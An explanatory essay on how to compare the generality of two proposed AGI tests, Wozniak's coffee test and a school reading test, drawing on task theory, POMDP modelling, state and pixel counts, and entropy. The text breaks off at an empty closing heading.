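# Comparing the generality of very different tasks: making coffee and learning to read

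## What would it mean for one task to be more general than another?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with roughly the breadth of human ability, as opposed to a program that does one job. Researchers have proposed many tests for recognising such a machine. In the coffee test, a robot enters a house it has never seen and makes a cup of coffee. In the reading test, a machine works through a grade school's reading curriculum and takes the same assessments as the children. The researchers who proposed these tests thought that passing either would require general ability. There is no agreed way to tell which would require more, partly because a task can be "more general" in several senses.

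### Two tests from one workshop

Both tests appear in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), which describes seven scenarios for assessing AGI. Each scenario is a set of tasks together with the environment in which a system must do them. The article was published in *AI Magazine* as a roadmap for the field, following a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009.

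The coffee test comes from a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted that anyone would ever build a robot that could walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) traces the remark to a July 2007 *PC World* interview. One of the workshop's participants turned it into a test and described it soon afterwards in the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*.

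The robot starts at the front door of an ordinary house or apartment. It has to ring or knock, explain itself to whoever answers, and go in when invited. It then has to find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee the way the householder likes it, and serve it in another room. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the team behind the robot and no special knowledge of robotics. The robot may ask questions, and sometimes must, but nobody may help it physically. Adams and colleagues also list some smaller hazards: the robot may have knocked at the wrong door, it must not bump into the pets, and it should know, or work out, that a drip pot can still be used without its top but a percolator can't.

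It was unclear from the start how high a bar the coffee test sets. The participant who proposed it called it a *pons asinorum* for AGI with a body, after the early theorem in Euclid at which weak students traditionally got stuck. The same account mentions a complaint that the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation, sets the bar too high. By 2012, a second text was using nearly the same sentence to call the coffee test a "Turing test equivalent". Neither text offers a way to decide whether the test is an early hurdle or a final exam.

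A machine can take the reading test without a body. The test starts with picture books, some of which tell most of the story in pictures, so the machine has to recognise the characters, work out what each is doing from a still picture, and match them to the people in the text. Early chapter books follow, in which the words tell the story and the pictures add to it. The machine has to answer questions about what a text states and what it only implies, turn print into speech and back, and tell fiction from information and read each accordingly. Finally, it has to judge the text by asking what the author wanted, whether the book is fair, whether it contains misinformation, and whether it could have been better. Adams and colleagues thought this last task was new to people working on language understanding.

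### What the roadmap did instead of measuring

Adams and colleagues wanted to compare tasks from different scenarios because they thought the greatest impediment to progress was the lack of a common framework in which groups could compare results. If one group builds a kitchen robot and another builds a reading machine, neither can tell who is further along without a way to relate the two tasks. Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016) made the same complaint about AI as a whole in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*. An aeronautical engineer can change the wind speed in a simulation and know what the change means for the aeroplane, but AI researchers, they argued, have no comparable theory of tasks. Researchers pick tasks case by case and cannot easily compare performance across them, whether the tasks are similar or different.

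The roadmap offers a list and a chart instead of a measure. The list has 14 areas of human competence, including perception, memory, planning, social interaction and physical action, each with a few subareas. It was meant to help researchers think up tasks for each scenario. The roadmap acknowledges that the list is intuitive, and says that cognitive science could not supply anything close to a complete and rigorous one.

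The chart places the seven scenarios as milestones on the way to full human-level intelligence. Its two axes come from developmental psychology. One shows Jean Piaget's stages, which run from the infant's sensing and grasping to the adolescent's reasoning about hypothetical events. The other shows three ideas from Lev Vygotsky, who stressed the social side of development: speech that turns inward and becomes thought, the things a child can do only with help, and the tools a culture passes on, such as books and calculators. A scenario's position shows roughly what stage of human development it calls for, but does not determine how general it is. For example, a teenager's logic exercise belongs to a much later stage than a toddler's hunt for a hidden toy, but the exercise may come in only one format, while the toddler can hunt in any room of any house.

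Adams and colleagues also declined to rank the competencies, though they granted that some look simpler and earlier than others. Research groups take up the same abilities in opposite orders. Developmental roboticists tend to start with perception and movement and leave language for later, while groups that build on formal logic often do the reverse, so any fixed ranking would have favoured some groups' programmes over others. That was a sensible practical reason for twelve people with different approaches to avoid a ranking, but one could still exist.

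Adams and colleagues raised a deeper obstacle when discussing the formal definition of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. Roughly, that definition averages the reward a system can earn over all possible environments of a certain kind, with more weight on those that a short program can describe. They replied that human intelligence is not general in this sense. It is biased towards the class of environments in which it develops, which includes kitchens and classrooms, and formalising that class in detail was, they wrote, "largely an unsolved problem". They conceded that they saw no obvious way to measure progress precisely with their scenarios and competencies. Two years later, in *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2014), one of the workshop's organisers, still thought that testing a finished system might be fairly straightforward but that measuring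 partial progress was not.

### What a task is, and what its generality is not

A task is a goal that a system must reach in an environment, together with a rule for scoring success. The environment is everything outside the system that its actions affect and its inputs come from. For the coffee robot, this is the house and whoever lives there. An instance is one case of the task, such as one kitchen, or one book with its questions. A policy is the rule or program a system uses to choose actions based on what it has observed.

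Whether one task is more general than another can also depend on how much failure we tolerate in each. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) scores performance on every task from 0 to 1 and calls a policy acceptable if its expected score is at least $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. If a good cup of coffee scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a robot that succeeds in 19 out of 20 homes has an expected score of 0.95, so it is acceptable at a tolerance of 0.05 but not at any stricter one.

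Task generality is, loosely, how wide a range of situations or abilities success demands. It is easily confused with difficulty, which is how much skill, search or effort success takes. Long multiplication by hand can be difficult without being general. Multiplying a pair of twenty-digit numbers takes four hundred single-digit products, plus all the carrying and adding, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. Many people would find it harder work than making coffee, yet the steps are the same every time and don't require finding out anything about the world. Hernández-Orallo separates the difficulty of acquiring a policy from the difficulty of applying it to an instance. In this case, children learn the rule at school, and the labour comes from applying it to long numbers.

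When people informally rank proposed tests of AGI, they often rank them by difficulty. MIRI, for instance, lists a test in which a robot enrols at a university and earns a degree, and rates it as probably more challenging than making coffee. That rating is a guess about difficulty, and even difficulty has only rough measures. *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents* (2024) lists measures such as human completion time and ratings by a dataset's authors or a language model, and suggests that an objective measure would help.

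Complexity is different again. It is how much it takes to describe a task and its environment. One of Hernández-Orallo's examples is a task in which the agent must output a long fixed text, the same text in every trial. If the text has no pattern, a full description of the task is about as long as the text, and yet it is hard to think of a narrower task. (Usage varies here. Ho, Farid and Majumdar (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Comparing the Complexity of Robotic Tasks*, use "complexity" for the computation a robot must do while it acts, which is closer to difficulty.)

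Then there is the generality of a system, meaning how wide a range of tasks it can do. Much of the recent writing on generality concerns this. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) defines it as expected performance over a task distribution, which is a set of tasks with weights for how much each counts:

$$\mathcal{G}_\mu(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\left[\Pi(\tau, A; B)\right]$$

Here $A$ is the system, $B$ its budget of resources, $\tau$ a task drawn from the distribution $\mu$, and $\Pi$ the performance score. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) recommends evaluating models for generality across tasks instead of intelligence. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a five-level scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that runs from an agent with a single specialty to one that can do the full range of human cognitive tasks. These approaches all measure the generality of systems, not of tasks. The formula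 only averages performance over tasks, using weights that someone chose beforehand. Even if making coffee and learning to read each had half the weight, the result would not show which task is more general.

### Four candidate meanings

A task could be called more general if it covers more kinds of instances, but the number of kinds depends on how they are sorted, and an extra kind may require nothing more of the solver. Counting instances instead would not help, since long multiplication has infinitely many and is still narrow. Every home is a new case for the coffee robot, with its own layout, pot and owner. The reading curriculum is a finite set of books, but they can be about anything from farms to the moon. Making coffee probably covers more kinds if they are defined by physical arrangement, and learning to read probably covers more if they are defined by subject matter. Hernández-Orallo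 splits addition into sums of the form $0+x$ and all the others. These look like two kinds, but removing the first does not make addition any easier to master, since the general rule handles those sums anyway.

Alternatively, the more general task is the one whose solution helps solve more other tasks. For Hernández-Orallo, one task covers another when, at zero tolerance, finding a policy for both takes no more effort than finding a policy for the first alone. Ho and colleagues set a stricter condition, that every policy that solves the first task must convert into a policy for the second by translating what the robot observes and what it does. The difference matters for making coffee because robots could pass the test in different ways. A robot that had learned its way around kitchens could probably also make tea and load a dishwasher, and the test's proposer argued that building such a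 learner was the only economical way to pass. A robot that somehow passed using a huge stock of memorised routines might do nothing else. A reading machine might go on to answer letters or follow a manual. Success at one task does not obviously bring success at the other, since a reading machine without arms cannot pour coffee, and a coffee-making robot that follows spoken directions may be unable to spot an unfair book.

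A more mathematical option is to compare the simplest policies that solve each task, and to call the task with the more complex one more general. Hernández-Orallo defines the relevant quantity as

$$K^{[\epsilon]}(\mu) = \min_{\pi \in \mathcal{A}^{[\epsilon]}(\mu)} L(\pi)$$

which is the length $L$ of the shortest policy $\pi$ in the set $\mathcal{A}^{[\epsilon]}(\mu)$ of acceptable policies for the task $\mu$. (The notation here leaves out the number of trials.) He offered it as a first measure of difficulty, and using it for generality is a further step. The step has some appeal, because a task that makes many unrelated demands ought to need a long program. The shortest coffee policy must contain, or be able to acquire, control of an arm and a working knowledge of taps, lids and strangers; the shortest reading policy needs a vocabulary and much of what a child knows about people. Nobody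 knows which is longer. The fixed-text task is a warning too, since its shortest policy can be as long as one likes, given a long enough text without a pattern.

Finally, a task might be more general because it involves more abilities, though the count depends on how finely one divides them. Making coffee seems at first to involve more, since it requires vision, navigation, handling objects, speech, planning and some tact, while reading requires language, inference, critical judgement and the interpretation of pictures. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) divides human cognition into ten equally weighted components, and reading and writing together make up one of them. The roadmap's list of 14 areas includes physical action, with four subareas, but has no separate area for reading.

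Hernández-Orallo thought that the breadth of a task might be made precise by studying how difficulty changes when tasks are combined or split up. He also allowed that this attempt might lead to the conclusion that task breadth is not a meaningful notion. That doubt seems fair given how easily the four meanings diverge, at least about any single notion meant to cover all four.

### When neither task comes out ahead

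Asking which task is more general assumes that one of them must be, unless they tie. That is true in a total order, where any two items can be compared, as people can by height. A partial order also allows incomparable pairs, in which neither item is at least as general as the other. It still requires that every item be at least as general as itself, and that if A is at least as general as B, and B as C, then A is at least as general as C. If A and B are each at least as general as the other, they count as equivalent. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024), a paper on automated planning, gives the standard terms "chain" for a set in which every pair is comparable and "antichain" for a set in which no pair is.

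The simplest way to get a partial order is by inclusion. *A Minimum Exact Disjunctive Basis for Two-Robot Solvability Profiles* (2026) ranks one robot setting at least as high as another exactly when every task solvable in the second is solvable in the first. Two settings are incomparable if each allows a task the other does not. Tasks can be ordered in a similar way. Making coffee or tea, whichever the householder asks for, includes making coffee, so it is at least as general. On a larger scale, Adams and colleagues describe the coffee test as a special case of Nils Nilsson's broader employment test, in which machines must be able to do most of the work that people do for pay. Inclusion does not order making coffee and learning to read, because neither task includes the other.

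Ho and colleagues prove that their conversion relation is a partial order, provided that the permitted translations can be chained together and include one that changes nothing. They mention driving in two different cities as a pair that may have no straightforward ordering, because each city may be challenging in its own way. If two driving tasks can lack an ordering, there is little reason to expect one between making coffee and learning to read. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) explains that agents have no single ranking, because performance has many dimensions, until somebody imposes an aggregate such as equal weights on all tasks. Somebody could likewise rank the two tests by adding up scores for kinds of instances, tasks unlocked, policy length and abilities, but the choice of weights might well decide which test came out ahead.

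Incomparable tasks are not equally general tasks. If making coffee and learning to read were equally general, then the task of making coffee or tea, if it is broader than making coffee at all, would also have to be broader than learning to read. If adding tea does not seem to make the task broader than reading, coffee and reading were not equally general. Incomparability is also different from ignorance, though the two are hard to tell apart in practice, because two tasks may have a definite order that nobody has worked out. To show that coffee does not reduce to reading on Ho and colleagues' definition, one would have to produce a reading policy that no permitted translation turns into a coffee policy. Proving that no such translation exists would require a full description of both tasks, including the kitchen.

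## What would a formal model of the physical world have to contain?

To prove anything about how making coffee and learning to read are related, or to compute a measure of either, we need a formal model of both. Such a model describes mathematically what can happen in the task and what counts as success. AI researchers usually start with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), although Hernández-Orallo and others have criticized this template. Anyone who tries to write a POMDP for the coffee test will fairly soon find parts of a kitchen that nobody knows how to describe mathematically.

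### The standard template

A POMDP has the following parts:

- a set of states $S$, where a state is a complete description of the environment at one moment;
- a set of actions $A$ that the system can take;
- a transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability that the environment moves to state $s'$ when the system takes action $a$ in state $s$;
- a set of observations $\Omega$, with a rule $O(o \mid s', a)$ for the probability that the system receives observation $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$;
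- a reward $R(s, a)$, a number that scores what the system does;
- a starting distribution $b_0(s)$, which gives the probability of each state at the outset.

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and the action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still matters. "Partially observable" means the system has to infer the state from observations.

Suppose an opaque kettle is either full or empty, with equal probability. The robot can lift it, and a sensor in its wrist then reads "heavy" nine times in ten if the kettle is full and two times in ten if it is empty. There are two states, and lifting doesn't change them. After one "heavy" reading, the probability that the kettle is full is

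$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.82$$

The robot can lift the kettle again, which takes time, or switch it on. Once the modeller assigns rewards to these choices, anyone can calculate the best policy. The model is also small enough to test short programs in turn until one does well enough, which gives the policy length that Hernández-Orallo defined.

### Filling it in for coffee

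The actions are the easy part of the model, because the robot's maker can list the motor commands and the sounds the loudspeaker can produce. But this list ties the model to one robot. *Lifeworld Analysis*, a 1997 paper on how agents fit their surroundings, points out that agents with different senses and actions inhabit different task environments, even if their goals and physical surroundings are the same.

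The observations are also easy to list, since a camera can produce only a finite number of images. The observation rule is much harder to write, because it has to give the probability of each image for each state of the kitchen. That means working out how light from a particular window falls on a steel kettle or passes through a half-full jar.

The states have to include everything that could affect what happens next. That means the contents of every cupboard, the water level in the machine, the position of the cat, and whether the milk has gone off. It also means what the householder has already told the robot, what she knows about her own kitchen, and how she likes her coffee.

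Most of the difficulty is in the transition rule. Physicists have equations for the flow of water, but applying them to pouring requires knowing the shape of the spout, the tilt of the pot and the level of the water in more detail than a household robot is likely to measure. It also takes a lot of computing to model a few seconds of pouring. Unfamiliar mechanisms present a different problem, because there is no equation for coffee machines in general. An engineer with one machine and its manual could write down what each button does. But the robot has to use whatever machine is on the counter, so the model needs an entry for every machine anyone might own, including those with faults, such as a lid that has to be held down.

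No known law predicts what the householder will do. The robot may ask her where the coffee is, so the transition rule must assign a probability to every reply she might give, including an unhelpful one such as "where it always is". It must also cover what she does if the robot opens the wrong cupboard or if the phone rings.

In principle, the starting distribution has to list every home the robot might enter, in every condition, with a probability for each. Somebody has to choose those probabilities, and the choice can affect any measure computed from them.

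A formal model would also have to define the reward. The robot must make the coffee to the householder's taste. In a trial, we can measure this by asking her, though she may praise a bad cup out of politeness. A model can't rely on asking her, because it would have to state in advance what she would think of every possible cup.

### Counting the states

One might hope to skip the details and compare tasks by the number of states. Suppose a kitchen has 20 movable objects, each of which can be in any of 50 places, and that several objects can share a place, as cups share a shelf. The number of arrangements is

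$$50^{20} \approx 10^{34}$$

If the modeller divides each place into ten smaller ones, the number becomes $500^{20}$, or about $10^{54}$. It has grown by a factor of $10^{20}$, but the kitchen is the same and making coffee in it is no harder. Taking logarithms to express the two counts in bits gives about 113 and 179, which are easier to handle but still depend on the grid.

The level of detail in the model can also reverse a comparison with reading. A 1,000-character page of a children's book, written with an alphabet of 30 symbols, can take $30^{1000}$ forms, or about $10^{1477}$, far more than the number of states in a coarser model of the kitchen. But if the modeller treats a spoonful of ground coffee as 1,000 separate grains, each in one of 50 places, the grains alone have $50^{1000}$ arrangements, or about $10^{1699}$, which is more than the page has. Both kitchen counts are valid,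 but they depend on how finely the modeller chose to describe the kitchen, which the test does not specify.

Belenchia (2021), in *Towards a Theory of Causally Grounded Tasks*, answers this by making the level of detail part of the task. On this view, a coarse and a fine description of the same kitchen define two different tasks, so we should expect their counts to differ. The level of detail isn't arbitrary, because the body limits it. People think about doing the dishes at the scale of plates and hands because that is what their eyes can see and their hands can move. Doing the dishes with thousands of nano-robots would be a different task.

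This partly fixes the grain. If the same robot, with the same cameras and hands, took both the coffee test and the reading test, there would be a common limit to how finely it made sense to describe either. But the coffee test does not specify a robot, so there would be as many coffee tests as there are robot bodies, and each could compare differently with reading. The model also needs at least some detail that the robot cannot sense, because that detail can affect the score. A robot without a sense of taste cannot tell that the beans are stale, but the householder who scores the test can.

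### Filling it in for reading

Much of the reading test fits the template easily. The environment is a book, a set of questions, and a record of which page is open and which answers the machine has given. The actions are turning a page and producing an answer. The observations are the characters on the page, or a scan of it, and the text is finite and exact. The transition rule is nearly trivial, since turning page 11 leads to page 12 and the words do not change while the machine computes.

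Scoring is the difficulty, because the right answer to a question about a text can depend on facts outside it. Suppose that in a story a girl leaves her ice cream on a sunny wall, goes indoors to look for her shoes, and cries when she comes back. A child who is asked why she cried will answer that the ice cream had melted. That isn't in the story, and nothing in a model of the text implies it. The answer is right because the sun melts ice cream and children get upset when that happens. Whether a book is fair, or contains misinformation, depends even more on things outside the book.

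For a fixed set of books, an answer key avoids this problem. The model is then complete, at least for questions with short answers, but it covers only one exam, and a program that had stored the key would pass without reading anything. A model of the ability the test is meant to detect would have to include the books and questions the machine has not yet seen, with the right answer to each, and no finite text contains those. The starting distribution has the same problem here as for homes.

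Both tasks depend on a world that nobody has modelled, but the coffee test depends on it more, because that world affects every step. If the robot grips a cup slightly too hard, the cup breaks and the rest of the test changes. In the reading test, the world matters only for the range of books and questions and for judging answers, and mostly at the level of detail found in books for children. A reader needs to know that ice cream melts, but not how fast a given scoop melts on a given wall. Reading is therefore easier to model, but not necessarily less general, since a task can be easy to write down in part and still draw on nearly everything a child knows.

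### A theory of tasks

Thórisson and colleagues think that AI researchers could build up the missing descriptions gradually, as engineers did for aircraft. When a company needs an aeroplane to carry 300 passengers across the Atlantic within eight hours, engineers can use physics to turn those figures into preliminary design requirements. A theory of tasks would similarly connect a task's features to the demands it makes on an AI system. They also argue against a standard set of tests for every AI system, because no test could suit all systems and also discriminate between every pair of them, and any fixed set would eventually reward systems that specialise in those tests. If researchers could relate tasks to one another on their key dimensions, they wouldn't need a standard set.

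They want such a theory to let people do six things: compare tasks, whether similar or not; describe them more or less abstractly; estimate the time, energy and other resources they take, including those lost to errors; describe their complexity with measurable quantities, such as how much the system can observe and how long it waits for feedback; break them into subtasks; and build new tasks from old ones.

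Their outline starts with a world, which they write as

$$W = \langle V, F, S_0, D, R \rangle$$

Here $V$ is a set of variables, $F$ the dynamics that turn one state into the next, $S_0$ the initial state, $D$ the values each variable may take, and $R$ a set of relations that always hold. (This $R$ is not the reward of a POMDP.) An environment is a part of the world, or a view of it. The task includes the system's body but not its mind. The body consists of a list of variables the system can read and a list of those it can set. Every realistic task also has a deadline and an energy budget, since leaving them out would mean assuming unlimited time and energy.

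The worked example is a car on a frictionless surface, with a mass of 2 and 10 joules of energy. It must get from position 2 to beyond position 10. The system sees only the position and controls only the power. At full power, the energy runs out after one second and the car coasts past position 10 at 2.863 seconds. At 0.15 joules per second, it arrives after 9.865 seconds with 8.52 joules left. These results can be calculated from the description without building a car. But this description has only six variables, and Thórisson and colleagues accept that for doing the dishes or going out to buy bread, the variables and dynamics would be "quite large".

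They also suggest measuring a task by the share of all possible action sequences that solve it, which is the chance that a system acting at random would succeed. For tasks done one after another, the shares multiply. A bicycle lock with three dials of ten digits has a share of 1 in 10 for each dial and 1 in 1,000 for the whole code. The measure applies to any task with actions and a goal, so in principle coffee and reading could each have a figure. But the figure still depends on how finely the modeller divides the task into actions. Suppose a robot has to push a lever to the left for a full second, and can push only left or right. If it issues one command per second, a random robot succeeds half the time. If it issues ten, and all of them have to be "left", it succeeds once in 1,024 attempts.

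This outline has a further problem with reading, because it is for physical tasks and leaves out the mind. It can count only the time and energy the body uses, which for the reading machine means turning pages and giving answers. A comparison on those terms would put coffee far ahead, but only because the coffee robot has more to lift.

Later work has made some progress on simple cases. In *FraMoTEC*, Thorarensen, Thórisson and colleagues built a software prototype that assembles tasks from objects, motors, sensors and goals. They tried it on a one-dimensional car race with a budget of 60 seconds and 5,000 joules, and on a variant in which the system also had to switch on a plotter once it was in the right place. For a given task, the software can plot the least energy needed for each finishing time and show how close a learning system comes over 200 attempts. They also ran a simple controller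 on a made-up task in 10 dimensions and again in 20, and found that doubling the dimensions did not double the time and energy it needed. These experiments do compare tasks, but only tasks from the same family, built from the same parts. Thorarensen and colleagues called the software's powers of analysis "very limited", and left to future work the question of how adding a goal or a dimension changes the least time and energy a task requires.

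Belenchia proposed a measure called intricacy, which is meant to depend on the task's physics and not on who performs it. The preferred version is the smallest number of causal models that capture the relations leading to a goal, leaving out variables that don't affect the solution. Difficulty then depends on both the intricacy and how much a given system already understands. Belenchia grants that intricacy rises as the description gets finer, and that it would be extreme at the level of atoms. The example worked out in equations is the cart-pole problem, in which a system pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, with one control and four observed quantities. Eberding, Belenchia and colleagues (2022) published the idea in the proceedings of an AGI conference as *About the Intricacy of Tasks*. Pereyda (2022) proposed a separate measure of complexity for comparing domains. Talevi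 (2023) reviewed the line of work that began with Thórisson and colleagues, and concluded that no comprehensive framework yet covered all aspects of tasks. The theory seems able to handle a car on a line and a pole on a cart, but still far from able to handle a kitchen.

### Managing without a full model

Every model leaves something out, so a model of a kitchen can be incomplete and still useful. In *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark*, Rohrer sets two conditions for mathematical work meant to improve performance on real tasks. Its assumptions must not neglect or distort the essential characteristics of what it models, and it must be possible to put its results into practice. Rohrer adds that doing so is a good way to check the assumptions. Which characteristics are essential depends on what the model is for. A model good enough for predicting whether a robot will succeed at a task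 may not be good enough for judging how general that task is.

The most obvious substitute for a model of real kitchens is a household simulator, a program that calculates how objects move and what a robot's cameras would see. A simulator is already a formal model, because it has exact states and an exact transition rule. Researchers can run each version of a robot's software through thousands of virtual kitchens and measure its success rate. But the programmers faced the same missing laws as everyone else, and they often specified an outcome instead of calculating it. In AI2-THOR, a household simulator from the Allen Institute for AI, a mug under a coffee machine becomes full of coffee when the machine is switched on. That is a reasonable choice for studying how a robot finds mugs, but it leaves out the liquid and most of the mechanism.

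A researcher can then test the same robot in real kitchens and compare the two success rates. If it succeeds in 90 per cent of the simulated kitchens and 60 per cent of the real ones, the simulator leaves out something that affects this robot's performance. Engineers can use this gap, but it depends on the robot as well as the simulator, so a robot with a better grip or a worse camera may show a different one. Even a simulator with no gap would only predict success rates accurately. The researcher would still need to decide what to compute from it to say whether making coffee is more general than learning to read.

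Another possibility is to sample real homes instead of modelling them. This is close to how the coffee test works, since the real kitchen supplies the physics and the householder supplies her own behaviour and taste. A sample gives only an estimate of the robot's success rate, however. If a robot succeeds in 19 of 20 randomly chosen homes, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 75 to 99.9 per cent. With 95 successes in 100 homes, it narrows to between 89 and 98 per cent. These intervals assume that the homes are a random sample of the homes one cares about, but people who volunteer to let in a robot may have tidier kitchens, or more patience, than most. In *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues say that testing on representative situations is suitable when the variation in a task is well known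 or sufficiently controlled, and no real adaptation is required. Neither condition clearly holds for a robot in a stranger's house.

A good sample of homes may be enough for someone who wants to buy a coffee robot, but it doesn't help compare making coffee with learning to read. Suppose the robot succeeds in 95 per cent of homes and a reading machine passes 80 per cent of its assessments. Reading might be the more general task, or the school might have set a high pass mark, or the robot's builders might have had more money. Thórisson and Bieger (2015) complained that most evaluation methods yield a single score that cannot be compared with performance on other tasks. Sampling more homes only makes such a score more precise. Averaging across tasks doesn't solve this either. Bieger and colleagues point out that an average measures how efficiently a system learns only if the scores are on a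 common scale and are corrected for the size and complexity of each task. That correction requires the kind of measure that is missing.

The remaining option is to accept a coarse model. One could divide the coffee test into twelve steps, including finding the kitchen, filling the machine and pouring, and give each a 98 per cent chance of success. If the steps are independent, the robot succeeds with probability $0.98^{12}$, or about 78 per cent. Such a model is easy to build and to check, since one can watch the robot pour a few hundred times and see whether it succeeds about 98 per cent of the time. It may well meet Rohrer's conditions for predicting success.

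A model that treats pouring as a single step is probably not an adequate basis for comparing generality, because it takes for granted the ability to pour and whatever the robot had to learn about spouts, lids and different kinds of pot. Much of the case for calling the coffee test general rests on those things. Belenchia openly allows this shortcut. If a system can already open doors, the modeller may treat "open door" as one basic action, and what the system already knows is not part of its task. Describing the task in elementary motor commands instead brings back the original difficulty. A modeller could take the same shortcut with reading by treating "understand the sentence" as one step. It would then be possible to compute a figure for each task, but which figure is larger may depend mostly on how much each modeller included in a step.

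## Why does counting pixels not measure a task's complexity?

Counting pixels, the dots that make up a digital picture, seems to get around the lack of a model. The number of states in a kitchen depended on how finely the modeller divided it, but a camera divides its picture in a fixed way. Anyone can count the pixels without knowing what the picture shows, so the count requires no equations for pouring or theory of householders. The same method works for reading, since a camera can photograph a page as easily as it can a coffee machine. It also seems reasonable that a system with more input has more to deal with.

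### Counting coffee and reading

Suppose the robot takes five minutes to make coffee, and its camera records 640 by 480 pixels in colour, with 24 bits per pixel and 30 frames per second. (The figures in this example are illustrative.) The video takes up

$$640 \times 480 \times 24 \times 30 \times 300 \approx 6.6 \times 10^{10} \text{ bits}$$

Suppose also that the school's reading adds up to six million words. Leaving out the pictures, and allowing 6 characters per word and 8 bits per character, the text takes up

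$$6{,}000{,}000 \times 6 \times 8 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{8} \text{ bits}$$

On this count, making coffee is about 230 times larger than learning to read. Now suppose the same words fill 24,000 letter-size pages, and someone scans them in greyscale at 300 dots per inch. Each page is 2,550 by 3,300 dots, with 8 bits per dot, so the scans take up

$$24{,}000 \times 2{,}550 \times 3{,}300 \times 8 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{12} \text{ bits}$$

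Reading is now about 24 times larger than coffee, but only the encoding, the form in which the input reaches the system, has changed. The words, questions and right answers are the same.

The example compares a single cup of coffee with a whole curriculum. To correct for this, we would have to decide how many homes to count as equivalent to one curriculum. At 24 homes, the video and the scans would take up about the same number of bits, but we can't tell from either test whether 24 is the right number.

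### Resolution, noise and short inputs

Changing the resolution changes the count without changing the task. If the robot had a 4K camera running at 60 frames per second, its five-minute video would take up about $3.6 \times 10^{12}$ bits, and making coffee would again have the higher count. Scanning the pages at 61 dots per inch instead would give them about as many bits as the original video. Resolution does matter until the reader can make out the letters, but more pixels beyond that point help little. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, gave seven AI models the same questions as text and as pictures of text. Most of the models were about as accurate at half resolution as at full resolution, and did much worse below that.

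Pictures with the same number of pixels can also show very different problems. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, drew mazes of different sizes as pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 96 of the 100 mazes in the main set, which went up to 13 by 13 squares, but only 4 of 10 mazes of 20 by 20. Part of the drop came from a limit on answer length, which the model reached on two of the ten larger mazes.

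Pixels can also be pure noise. If the householder has left an old television on between stations, the static fills part of the robot's view and changes in every frame, but it has nothing to do with coffee. The robot may have to learn to ignore it, but that is little to learn for so many pixels. Extra pixels may even add no work. *TokenSwap* (2026) tested models on questions in which pictures replaced some of the words. Replacing one word lowered accuracy by 13.5 percentage points. Keeping all the words and adding plain white pictures of the same size changed accuracy by no more than one point.

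A short input can pose a hard problem. "Was the book fair?" is 18 characters long, or 144 bits, and is among the more demanding questions in the reading test. The book is part of the input too, but a book twice as long isn't twice as hard to judge. Sokoban is a cleaner example, because everything that matters is on the board. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. A 10-by-10 board takes 100 symbols to write down, however many boxes it has. *Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 on such boards, given as text. The model solved 77.3 per cent of the boards with one box but only 53.3 per cent of those with three.

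### Entropy and compression

An obvious repair is to count information instead of pixels. Shannon entropy, named after the mathematician Claude Shannon, measures how unpredictable something is. If the possible pictures have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, their entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a picture that is always the same has an entropy of zero, however many pixels it contains. Enlarging a picture by copying each pixel four times adds no entropy, since the small picture determines the large one.

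In principle, this also removes the reversal between coffee and reading. Shannon estimated that printed English carries roughly one bit per character, so six million words carry about $3.6 \times 10^7$ bits. If the pages are perfectly clean and the typeface and layout are known, the words determine every dot, so the scans carry the same number of bits as the text.

Real scans contain noise, though, and noise has as much entropy as pixels can hold. If the scanner randomizes only the last of each dot's 8 bits, the 24,000 pages gain about $2 \times 10^{11}$ bits, more than 5,000 times the information in the words and about three times the size of the raw coffee video. Similarly, if black-and-white static on the kitchen television fills a tenth of the robot's view, it adds about $2.8 \times 10^8$ bits in five minutes, nearly as many as the six million words took up as plain characters.

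Entropy also requires a probability for every possible picture, which brings back the problem of choosing a starting distribution. And it doesn't measure how hard a short input is to solve. For example, a Sokoban board has zero entropy if every machine gets the same one, even though each machine still has to solve it.

We can avoid the probabilities by compressing the video or the scans with a standard program and measuring the size of the result. Blank margins and repeated frames shrink to almost nothing. The combined size of the compressed file and the program that unpacks it is also an upper limit on the original's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

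However, the result depends on the compressor. An ordinary one doesn't recognise letters, so a scanned page stays much larger than the same page typed. If the compressor has to preserve every pixel exactly, it can't shrink static either. The compressors used for online video remove much of the noise by discarding detail that people rarely notice. At one million bits per second, the robot's five minutes of video would shrink from $6.6 \times 10^{10}$ bits to $3 \times 10^8$. But these compressors are designed for human eyes, so one might blur the fill line on the kettle, which the robot needs, and keep the pattern on the curtains.

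A good enough compressor might have to understand what it compresses. The Hutter Prize, a contest for compressing a large body of text, is based on the idea that compressing well is closely related to intelligence. For example, a program that uses the fact that ice cream melts in the sun can better predict that the girl in the earlier story will cry, and so store the story in fewer bits. But the size of the file then depends on how much knowledge the compressor uses, and the file still includes every detail of the text, whether or not the detail matters to any question.

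### Counting only the differences that matter

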